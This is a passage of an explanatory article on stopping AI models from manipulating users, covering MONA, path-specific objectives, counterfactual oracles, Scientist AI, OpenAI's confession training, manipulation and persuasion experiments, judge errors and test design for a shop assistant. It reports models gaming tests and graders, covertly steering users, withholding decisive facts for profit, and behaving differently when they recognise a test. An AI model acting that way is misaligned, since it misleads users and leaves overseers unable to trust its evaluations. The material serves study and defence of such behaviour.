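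Suppose the task is to write a program that recognises prime numbers. A model could write tests that include both primes and other numbers, or it could test only primes, in which case a program that always answers "yes" will pass. With illustrative rewards and no discounting, the two methods treat the test-writing step as follows:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total that ordinary training uses | Reward that MONA uses |
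|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes and other numbers | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Primes only | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

In the experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests and then programs that did not solve the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both models tried the trick at some point, but only ordinary training reinforced it. As the last column shows, MONA doesn't penalise the trick. It leaves the model's earlier habits in place, so it helps most if those habits are good.

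Another experiment is closer to manipulation, because the model learned to influence a decision through its tone. It had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, without mentioning nationality. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

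The hidden signals came back when the researchers changed how they calculated approval. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the reward, instead of asking an overseer for a forecast. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards, so they criticise hindsight feedback.

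MONA has the opposite weakness. The MONA paper states that the method cannot stop a model from earning approval in a single step by flattering the user. A model can also gain approval by persuading the overseer that a step will be useful. MONA would remove the incentive to spend weeks making a user dependent to get better ratings later, but not the incentive to tell her tonight that her report is perfect. Hindsight feedback would help with the report, since she would rate the answer after her board meeting.

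MONA's main drawback is that a model trained with it won't learn good strategies that its overseers fail to recognise. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a 2016 game, top players at first thought its move 37 was a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for future systems whose plans people cannot follow. They do not recommend it for current systems, where they think developers can still rely on monitoring.

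### Leaving the user's beliefs out of the reward

MONA ignores every later reward, including those a system earns by honest planning. A more selective method would ignore only the reward a system gains by changing the user's mind. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes how to do this by tracing the routes through which an action affects the reward.

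Imagine a news assistant that earns a point whenever a reader opens an article. An article can earn a point directly, because she finds it interesting. It can also change her beliefs, which then affect what she opens later. The method has three steps:

1. The developer draws a diagram of these causes and marks the parts of it that the system should not use as a means. The researchers call such a part *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs.
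2. The developer estimates how the delicate part would develop under some default behaviour, such as showing articles at random.
3. During training, the developer calculates the reward for each action as if the delicate part had developed in that default way.

Ordinary training maximises the expected value of *U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ), where *a* is the system's action and *Z*ₐ is what the user believes as a result. The path-specific version maximises the expected value of *U*(*a*, *Z*₀), where *Z*₀ is what she would have believed under the default.

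Suppose the reader opens 50% of stories about local events and 40% of crime stories. After a month of crime stories, she would think her town was dangerous and would open 80% of them. Ordinary training can credit the crime stories with the 80%, which makes them a better choice than local events. The path-specific calculation credits them with 40%, because it assumes she never came to think her town was dangerous. The assistant therefore shows her local events.

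The same reasoning applies in the researchers' simplest test, in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and collects 10. An agent trained on the path-specific reward calculates the value of the short path as if the person were still in the way, gets 0, and takes the long path. If he falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it can respond to the path being clear but has no incentive to clear it.

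Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, treating users' preferences as delicate. The method slowed the drift in preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its accidental influence is mostly harmless, which the researchers call *stability*. If the articles that most interest a reader also happen to radicalise her, an accurate recommender will radicalise her even without an incentive to do so.

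The method would be harder to apply to an assistant that answers questions, because a good answer also works by changing beliefs. Telling the shopper that the £900 laptop is fast enough helps her by changing what she believes. An assistant whose reward ignored all changes in belief would earn no reward for informing her. The developer would have to protect some states of mind, such as her sense of urgency or her trust in the assistant, while letting others change. The researchers call this a complicated ethical decision. Developers would also struggle to observe users' beliefs and estimate what those beliefs would otherwise have been. Outside a simulation, experiments alone cannot establish effects that work through beliefs over several steps.

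### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

A forecast can mislead people and still come true. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing this month if nobody publishes a forecast. If an AI system publishes a forecast of 10%, the risk doesn't change, but if it publishes 99%, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. The second forecast is a *self-fulfilling prediction*, and a system rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to make it.

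In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed a forecaster, called a *counterfactual oracle*, that lacks this incentive. An *oracle* is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. For example, a computer might choose 100 of 10,000 forecasts at random, hide them from everyone, and later compare them with what happened. People read the other 9,900, but those forecasts don't affect the system's reward. The system cannot know in advance which forecasts the computer will hide, so it does best by treating every forecast as one that nobody will read.

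A common way to score a forecast *o* is −(*F* − *o*)², where *F* is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The best possible score is 0. The average scores for the two forecasts are:

| Forecast | Average score if people read it | Average score if it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of failure | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 99% chance of failure | −0.01 | −0.88 |

A system that learned from published forecasts would do better by predicting the bank run and thereby causing it, while one that learned only from hidden forecasts would do best by giving the 10% figure. The squared-error score is a *proper scoring rule*, so a forecaster gets its best average score by reporting the true probability.

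Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earned its normal profit if the prediction stayed hidden, and 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted figure if investors saw it. Publishing a prediction of 6 for a company with a normal profit of 6 would therefore raise its profit to 7.8. The network learned to predict the hidden outcomes almost perfectly but kept making errors on the published ones. A system trained on published forecasts could have avoided the error for this company by predicting 10.5, because publishing that figure would have raised the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

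The counterfactual forecast is therefore often wrong about the world in which people read it. This is an advantage when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent the predicted harm. If an oracle predicts that a bridge will collapse and engineers repair it, scoring the published forecast against what happened would penalise the oracle for a useful warning. The same paper describes a variant in which forecasts are hidden from readers only in the system's planning model, so nobody has to discard real forecasts.

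The original design hides 1% of the forecasts from people, and the system learns only from those. It works only for questions that a computer can score without anyone reading the answer. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone would test the treatment even when the forecast stays hidden. People must also not respond to a hidden forecast by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer. The scoring computer must also be safe from interference. Forecasts of prices or bank failures can meet these conditions, but most requests to an assistant can't, because nobody can measure whether an explanation helps unless someone reads it.

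### Question answerers without goals

A counterfactual oracle may still pursue reward, even though its design limits its incentive to manipulate. A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system with no goals, which it calls Scientist AI (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). Scientist AI would develop theories to explain its data and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without trying to please anyone or cause any particular outcome.

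Accuracy is not a safe goal by itself. Bengio and colleagues note that a system that tried to maximise its accuracy over many years might benefit from making the world more predictable. They therefore propose a fixed dataset and an objective that doesn't depend on what happens after the system answers. The system would also keep no memory between questions, and users could ask it what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

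The design also changes how the system learns from text. In pretraining, a language model learns to continue what people write, including lies and sales talk. Scientist AI would record who made each claim and treat its truth as a separate question. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record that the company made the statement, and the system would estimate from all the available evidence whether the product is safe. The aim is for the system to be able to predict what a salesman would tell a customer without adopting the salesman's way of talking.

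A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), sets out the argument formally. It requires *consequence-invariant* training, in which developers never reward or select a version of the system because of what its answers cause. Developers may not even choose between two versions by measuring which made fewer errors after release. They can add new observations to a later training run, but only as further data for the system to explain.

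The paper's system handles self-fulfilling predictions differently from the counterfactual oracle, by estimating what would happen if it published each possible forecast. For the bank, it would find that publishing 10% leads to a 10% risk and publishing 99% leads to a 99% risk, so both forecasts would be accurate. Separate code then chooses between them by a stated rule, such as preferring the one that leads to less harm. The choice still influences the world, but people can inspect the code that makes it.

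Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a trained predictor being dangerous would be at most one in a million.

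The proof is short, but showing that *C* and *R* are small is hard. The researchers argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies for safety, and the harm would require it to miss danger in 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

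They call this figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. In practice, the mistakes would probably be far from independent. A predictor that underestimated the risks of emotional dependence could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. Whether *R* is small therefore depends on how common simple errors with widespread effects are among randomly initialised predictors, and whether *C* is small depends on how much more common training makes them. The researchers say that neither *C* nor *R* can be computed directly in practice. Experiments could show that a proposed value is too low, but not prove that it is right.

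The guarantee also leaves out much of the problem, including honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, people who misuse accurate predictions, and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. The paper acknowledges that it only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since a network might contain beliefs that it cannot put into words. It argues for a design but does not test a working system, and it states what the conversion of ordinary text into attributed claims must achieve without providing a finished algorithm.

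A narrow assistant has to write, explain and carry out tasks, and Scientist AI would need additional software to do more than estimate probabilities. Developers would also give up training on user ratings, which they now use to make assistants helpful. More modestly, Scientist AI could check an ordinary assistant. Before the shop's assistant told a customer that only two laptops were left, it could estimate the chance that the claim was false and would rush her into buying.

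### Rewarding a model for admitting its lapses

The Redwood researcher found that models often oversold unfinished work but admitted the truth when he asked. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to make such admissions routinely. After the model answers the user, a system message prompts it for a second output, the *confession*. The confession must list the instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and mention any uncertainties.

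A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. OpenAI's researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where someone can turn himself in, collect a reward, and keep what he gained from the offence. This removes the model's incentive to hide a lapse when it confesses, but not its incentive to commit the lapse or hide it in the main answer.

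In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. These labels might have fooled a careless grader, but the model reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions and made-up facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model had broken instructions in 30% of its answers, it would have failed to confess about 15% of those violations. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confess to confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't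 recognise its mistake.

The researchers also trained a model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, which scored higher while becoming less accurate. Its confessions became more accurate even though the same grader scored them, and eventually the model admitted nearly every failure. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful report with evidence is usually easier to produce than an invented one that will convince the grader.

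*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that lying in a confession is probably harder than telling the truth today, but doubts that this will last. A more capable model might predict which false reports it can get away with. If it then reported that nothing was wrong, checking the confession would be as hard as checking the original work. An experiment on one model in 2025 cannot settle whether lying will remain harder as models improve.

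Confessions could help with some kinds of manipulation. A shop's AI assistant might report that it had left out the cheaper laptop even though the shopper had asked for a full comparison. But in a confession, the model assesses its answer against the instructions and policies that apply to it. If the shop had told the assistant to leave out the cheaper laptop, and no other policy forbade this, the assistant could honestly report no violations. Someone also has to read the confession, and OpenAI presents confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring models rather than as something users would see.

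### Which methods have developers tried on deployed assistants?

None of the studies reports using its method in an assistant that is open to the public. They differ in how close their tests came to one, and in what a developer would need to go further:

| Method | Closest test to a deployed assistant | What a developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight feedback | Two small Llama models, one of which 200 people used in a shopping study | A reliable simulator, or contact with users after their decisions |
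| MONA | Gemini 1.5 Flash on tasks with two steps | Overseers who can judge a step before its results are known |
| Path-specific objectives | A simulated recommender system | An estimate of what users would otherwise have believed |
| Counterfactual oracles | A small network that predicted fictional profits | Questions that a computer can score while the answers stay hidden |
| Scientist AI | A formal argument | A new way of preparing data and training a model |
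| Confessions | A version of GPT-5 Thinking | A second reward model, and someone to act on the reports |

Confessions came closest to practical use, because OpenAI applied them to a version of a leading model of the time and could add them without changing how it rewarded the main answer. Because that reward stays the same, confessions also do the least to remove the incentive to manipulate. In December 2025, OpenAI described the work as a proof of concept and said it planned to train confessions on a larger scale.

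Hindsight feedback addresses flattery and false reassurance more directly, and some businesses already have the data it needs. A shop knows which customers returned their laptops, and a software company can see whether a suggested fix still works a week later. A developer could use these real results instead of the simulator, but would then have to keep the assistant from influencing them. A simple precaution would be to have a separate system handle returns, and not reward that system when customers keep their laptops.

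## How is manipulation tested?

A developer who has tried to remove an assistant's reason to manipulate people still has to test whether it does. She can measure its *propensity*, which is how often it uses manipulative techniques under given conditions, and its *efficacy*, which is how much its influence changes what people believe or do. She needs to test these separately because neither reliably predicts the other.

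Suppose two shops each test an assistant on 1,000 shoppers. The first assistant invents a shortage for 300 of them, but does it so clumsily that only 3 buy a more expensive laptop than they need as a result. The second leaves out a decisive fact for 50 shoppers, and 40 of them buy the more expensive laptop. The second assistant manipulates a sixth as many people but sells about 13 times as many unnecessarily expensive laptops. Measuring efficacy alone wouldn't reveal manipulation either, because an assistant that gave everyone a full and accurate comparison might also change hundreds of shoppers' minds.

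### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured both properties in Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering three domains in each of three countries: the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave their opinion again. They then decided whether to act on it:

| Domain | What participants judged | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
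|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a policy, such as live facial recognition by police | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to divide an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one | Talk to a financial adviser | Invest a bonus in the chosen way |
| Health | Which of two supplements to take, one stronger and one with fewer risks | Talk to a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

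The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and they debriefed everyone afterwards. They randomly assigned about a third of participants to each of three conditions:

- Explicit steering: Gemini had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative cues.
- Non-explicit steering: Gemini had a covert goal but no instruction to use the cues. The researchers told it not to invent information or deceive the participant.
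- Information cards: participants read a set of cards that favoured one side and did not talk to Gemini.

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model search Gemini's replies for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. These figures cover only the policy conversations, because the researchers had checked the language model's accuracy only in that domain.

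They measured efficacy with *odds ratios*. In the policy experiments, 232 people switched to the model's side under non-explicit steering and 276 did not, so the odds of switching were 232/276 = 0.84. Among those who read the cards, 174 switched and 379 did not, for odds of 0.46. The odds ratio is 0.84/0.46, or about 1.83. A ratio of 1 would mean that Gemini and the cards worked equally well. In the table, the figure for explicit steering comes first in each cell, followed by the one for non-explicit steering:

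| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing opinion became much stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Opinion switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Gemini changed opinions more than the cards did in policy and finance, but its effects on behaviour were smaller. The differences in policy donations, requests for a financial adviser and both health commitments could easily be due to chance.

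One health result instead favored the cards. Under non-explicit steering, they strengthened the opinions of 58% of the people who were neutral or already leaned towards the position being promoted, compared with 50% for Gemini. Participants found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have made it keep closely to the information they supplied. The health cards were also written as focus-group reviews, which people may have found especially convincing.

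The odds ratios in the table depend on how persuasive the cards were. The cards strengthened opinions in only 17% of cases in finance, compared with 58% in health. Under explicit steering, Gemini strengthened opinions in 49% of cases in finance and 59% in health. Its odds ratio was nevertheless far higher in finance, partly because the finance cards persuaded so few people.

More frequent cues did not consistently make Gemini more successful. In the policy experiments, explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies with cues compared with non-explicit steering, but the two did not differ significantly in their effects on opinion and behaviour. Opinions tended to change more in conversations where Gemini maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources, and less where it appealed to fear or guilt. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear or guilt when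 someone was already resisting. In finance and health, explicit steering worked better on some measures, but there are no cue counts for those domains to show how much more manipulation it involved.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and policy, they were more likely to commit to an action even though their opinions strengthened less often. A developer who tested an assistant only on British shoppers could therefore misjudge its effect on Indian shoppers, and could miss an effect on purchases by measuring only opinions.

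The main limitation for narrow alignment is that Gemini always had a side to argue in the conversations with real people, so the 8.8% figure describes a model with a covert agenda rather than an ordinary assistant. The closest test of an ordinary assistant was a separate set of conversations in which the researchers told the model simply to help simulated participants decide. The judge found manipulative cues in 1.9% of those replies, compared with 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 64.5% under explicit steering. Both steered rates were more than twice those with real people, so the 1.9% may not carry over to real users either.

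The experiments also cannot separate the effect of manipulation from that of honest argument. Gemini can answer a person's particular doubts in conversation, which a card cannot do, and this alone could explain much of Gemini's advantage. To separate the two, researchers would need another group in which Gemini argued for the same side openly and accurately.

### Persuasion against experts

Accurate or not, information can be very persuasive in large amounts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, people discussed a UK policy by text without being told whether their partner was human. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade by providing information.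 The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the models moved them:

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
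| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Coaching did not significantly improve their results. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers slowed it to human speed and cut its messages from about 294 words to 55. Its factual claims then fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

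Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at detecting falsehoods. They were about as likely to think their partner had made things up whether a small or large share of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. In a follow-up to the opinion experiments, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

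These results are strong evidence about efficacy. They suggest that a shop could gain a lot by telling its assistant to sell, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced salespeople, spoken conversations or large purchases. The results provide little evidence about propensity, because the models were instructed to persuade. An assistant that persuades very well when asked might still give a shopper a balanced comparison otherwise.

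The results also don't show that the models won by manipulation. Giving someone relevant and accurate facts is rational persuasion. But a typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, or one every 23 seconds, which leaves little time to examine any of them. If an assistant relied on that pace to keep a shopper from noticing that claims were weak or false, it would be manipulating her even without appealing to fear or guilt.

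### Benchmarks with simulated users

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a language model as the user. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 scenarios covering emotional support, unclear rules, civic issues, consumer advice and life planning. Each of 13 models talked to a simulated user for four turns. GPT-4o played the user, and another copy of GPT-4o scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, for a maximum of 150.

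The strategies include fabrication, faked authority, false urgency, emotional blackmail, encouraging dependence, and pretending to concede a minor point to win a major one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, significantly above the other nine models. GPT-5.4 was among the most capable models but scored lower, so a more capable model does not necessarily score high.

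The judge also rated how independently each simulated user kept judging. Common strategies such as flattery were fairly weakly linked to loss of independence. The largest losses were linked to fabrication, faked authority and false concessions, which were rare. The DeepMind experiments found a similar mismatch between how often strategies were used and how well they worked, but the evidence here is weaker. The same judge scored both the manipulation and the user's resistance. The simulated user's instructions also gave it a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant targeted its weaknesses, so part of the apparent effect came from the instructions.

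Yue and colleagues describe some of CogManip's results as spontaneous manipulation, which would provide the missing measurement of a model without an agenda. They reran DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 under two new sets of instructions. One told the model to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first, and the other told it to pursue an outcome, such as steering the user towards an option or making her more dependent. For DeepSeek, the instructions to pursue an outcome raised the average scores for dependence by 0.70 and emotional blackmail by 0.36, while the instructions to put objectivity and autonomy first lowered them by 1.41 and 1.03. Fabrication fell under both sets, and Yue and colleagues infer that the original runs had revealed a tendency that needed no prompting.

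The prompt printed in the paper's appendix makes it doubtful that the main runs were free of pressure. It calls the model a "dialogue-guiding AI", gives it a hidden target and a list of the user's vulnerabilities, and asks it to plan how to reach the target. The main runs appear to have used this prompt. The benign runs come closer to a test without pressure, but they tested a model that had just been told to respect the user's autonomy. GPT-5.4's simulated users resisted about equally well under all the instructions, which is more encouraging than a low score under one of them.

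The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. The judge was instructed not to give a 0 lightly and to treat even one extra sympathetic sentence as possible manipulation. A total of 30 points, spread evenly, would mean 2 out of 10 on each strategy, which the scoring guide calls weak. Human annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, and their scores, adjusted for their different scoring habits, had a correlation of 0.459 with the judge's. The judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones (0.459² ≈ 0.21). CogManip can help a developer compare versions of a model, but it can't measure how often real users encounter manipulation.

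### Exposing the tactics to users

Other experiments test whether people can resist an assistant that is known to manipulate. One such experiment tested DISARM, a warning interface that Smith and colleagues built. Participants chose a topic, such as managing money, and sent seven to ten messages to a manipulative chatbot. About half of the participants saw a warning after the third reply and a label on each manipulative reply from then on.

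People without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a scale from 0 to 100, while those with it moved 3.3. The interface also lowered their trust in the chatbot's good intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7. Yet people with the interface questioned the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages and continued without any resistance in 40.5%. Most of those who pushed back disputed the advice or asked for something more specific.

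The experiment is good evidence that accurate labels protect people, but such labels would be hard to provide in a real product. Smith and colleagues took the labels from the chatbot's own plan, in which it had named a tactic before writing each reply. They had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but when two of the researchers labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, with kappa scores of 0.35 to 0.49 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A language model's labels scored 0.01 to 0.11 against theirs.

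The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it cannot show whether false warnings would lead people to reject good advice, such as a correct recommendation of the cheaper laptop.

### When the judge is wrong

DeepMind's judge did much better on clear examples than on borderline ones. In the clear set, it found 93.8% of the manipulative examples, and 92.8% of the examples it marked as manipulative were correctly marked. On a harder set of mostly borderline cases, it agreed with human annotators only 57.3% of the time. The human labels were also an uncertain standard, because the experts agreed little with the lay annotators and only slightly more with the judge.

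Even a good judge produces many false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are manipulative, and the judge catches 94% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other 980. It will flag about 19 replies that are manipulative and 20 that are not, so only about half of its alarms will be correct. A developer who used the raw count would report a manipulation rate of about 4% instead of 2%.

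People can check every reply the judge flags, but they also need to read a random sample of the replies it passed to find what it missed. Some false claims and omissions can't be detected from the conversation alone. A reader needs the stock records to tell that "only two left" is false, and the shop's catalogue to tell that an assistant has concealed a suitable laptop.

### How many conversations are enough?

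A perfect judge would still miss manipulation in conversations that nobody tested. The models that Williams and colleagues trained, for example, gave most users sound advice and manipulated only a small, susceptible group. If a system manipulates a share *f* of its users, and testers sample one conversation from each of *n* randomly chosen users, the chance that they find no manipulation is:

P(none found) = (1 − *f*)^*n*

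This assumes that the judge never misses anything and that the system manipulates the affected users in every conversation. For *f* = 2%, the chance is 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13% with 100 conversations and 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2% with 300. Rarer manipulation needs much larger samples:

| Share of users manipulated | Chance that 100 conversations miss it | Chance that 300 conversations miss it | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of finding a case |
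|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 0.2% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 22% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 2,995 |

The assumptions make these figures optimistic. If the judge catches only half of the manipulative conversations, the chance that a 300-conversation test misses a problem affecting 2% of users rises from 0.2% to 5%. If the system manipulates those users in only one conversation out of ten, even a perfect judge misses the problem 55% of the time. Even if a perfect judge finds no manipulation in 300 conversations, the result is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with manipulation in up to 1% of conversations. If a shop has a million customers who each have one conversation, up to 10,000 of them could be manipulated.

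Testers can do better than random sampling if they suspect that certain kinds of users are at risk. If all the simulated users are lonely, a few conversations will expose a system that manipulates every lonely user. Testers can also hold a shopper's question fixed and change one detail about her, such as whether she trusts salespeople or is in a hurry, but this works only for traits they think to vary.

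### When the model recognises a test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers, which may not be true if it can tell them apart. Test conversations often contain clues, such as an invented product, a shopper who mentions all her weaknesses at once, or an instruction to write down a strategy before replying. If a model manipulated 4% of real shoppers but recognised three-quarters of its tests and did not manipulate anyone in those, its measured rate would be only 1%. Running more test conversations would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

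Recognizing a test can also make a model look more manipulative. A model that is given a hidden target and a list of someone's vulnerabilities may take the scenario as a request to play a manipulator. This could partly explain the high scores in CogManip.

A developer can make tests more realistic and harder to recognise by building them from real conversations, with the customers' consent and their personal details removed. She can replay part of each conversation and let the model write the next reply. After release, she can use the same judge on real conversations and compare the rates of manipulation. A much higher rate in real use would suggest that the model had recognised the tests or that they were unrepresentative. She can also look for mentions of a test in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

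### A test plan for the laptop assistant

Suppose a shop wants to know whether its assistant is safe to release. The £900 laptop is enough for shoppers who edit short clips, but the shop earns more on the £1,400 one. Its developer could proceed as follows:

1. Test the assistant with its ordinary instructions and no sales target. The developer collects at least 300 conversations based on real enquiries and checks every claim about stock, price and performance against the shop's records.
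2. Repeat the same enquiries and change only the profit margins shown to the assistant. In half of the runs both laptops earn the same, and in the other half the £1,400 one earns more.
3. Add pressure. The developer first gives the assistant a sales target, then tells it outright to hurry shoppers. She reports these results separately, because they measure how it responds to a shop's instructions rather than what it does unprompted.
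4. Change the shopper. The same enquiry comes from someone confident, someone anxious and someone who says she always follows the assistant's advice, with enough conversations of each type to detect rare manipulation.
5. Have people check all the replies that the judge flags and a random sample of the rest. They need the catalogue and the stock records, and they shouldn't know which margins applied.
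6. Run a trial with real shoppers. Some use the assistant and others read a neutral comparison. After they choose, all of them see the full facts and can change their minds without charge.
7. Release the assistant to a small share of customers, with a separate system to handle returns, and compare its conversations with the tests.

The sixth step measures efficacy in a way that distinguishes help from harm. If many shoppers choose the £900 laptop after talking to the assistant and keep that choice once they know everything, the assistant has changed their minds by informing them. If they choose the £1,400 laptop and then switch back, the assistant has probably misled them, though the developer would need to read the conversations to tell whether it did so by manipulation or by mistake.

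The second step gives the clearest grounds for failing an assistant. Suppose the shop's margins on the two laptops are equal, and in 12 of 300 conversations the assistant doesn't tell shoppers with short clips that the £900 laptop is enough. When the shop earns more on the £1,400 laptop, the assistant leaves this out in 45 of 300. The rise from 4% to 15% is too large to be chance, and ignorance of the laptops can't explain it, because the shoppers' needs were the same in both cases. The assistant is withholding a decisive fact because of the shop's profit, and it fails the test even if all of those shoppers buy the £900 laptop.

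## Is serving immediate intent enough?

An assistant could pass every test for manipulation and still leave its user worse off, because it serves only what she wants now. Christiano himself objected that narrow value learning leaves out machines' better long-term plans, which would go far beyond the corrections a user can recognise as improvements. In his Arbital essay, he still defends the narrow approach, arguing that it can serve goals useful for almost any purpose, improve people's own thinking, and build large plans out of small tasks.

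### Christiano's defence

People pursue some goals because achieving them helps with nearly everything else. Christiano's examples include keeping effective control of one's AI systems, acquiring resources and influence, and better understanding the world and one's own wishes. A system might learn goals like these reliably and pursue them as inventively as it can. Suppose a bakery owner asks an assistant to cut her costs but leave every contract for her to sign. It might devise a delivery schedule she would never have thought of and can't fully understand, but she can see her bills fall, and she can cancel the arrangement. The assistant doesn't have to settle questions where her intuitions conflict, such as how to weigh her income against her staff's free time. It can also keep asking her what she wants as circumstances change.

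This partly answers Christiano's objection, because the owner can judge a plan by its results even if she doesn't understand it. But she could lose control without noticing, because control is harder to measure than costs. Over two years, the assistant might link her ordering, pricing and payroll so closely that she could no longer run the bakery without it, although she had approved every change. An assistant that had learned that "control" means signing the contracts would detect no problem. Christiano accepts that his argument requires a robust concept of meaningful control.

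Resources and influence raise other difficulties. A system may treat money as an end in itself and keep accumulating what the owner wanted to spend. Influence is partly competitive, so if every bakery in town gets an equally good assistant, they can't all win customers from one another. An assistant that built up the owner's influence without being asked would no longer be narrow.

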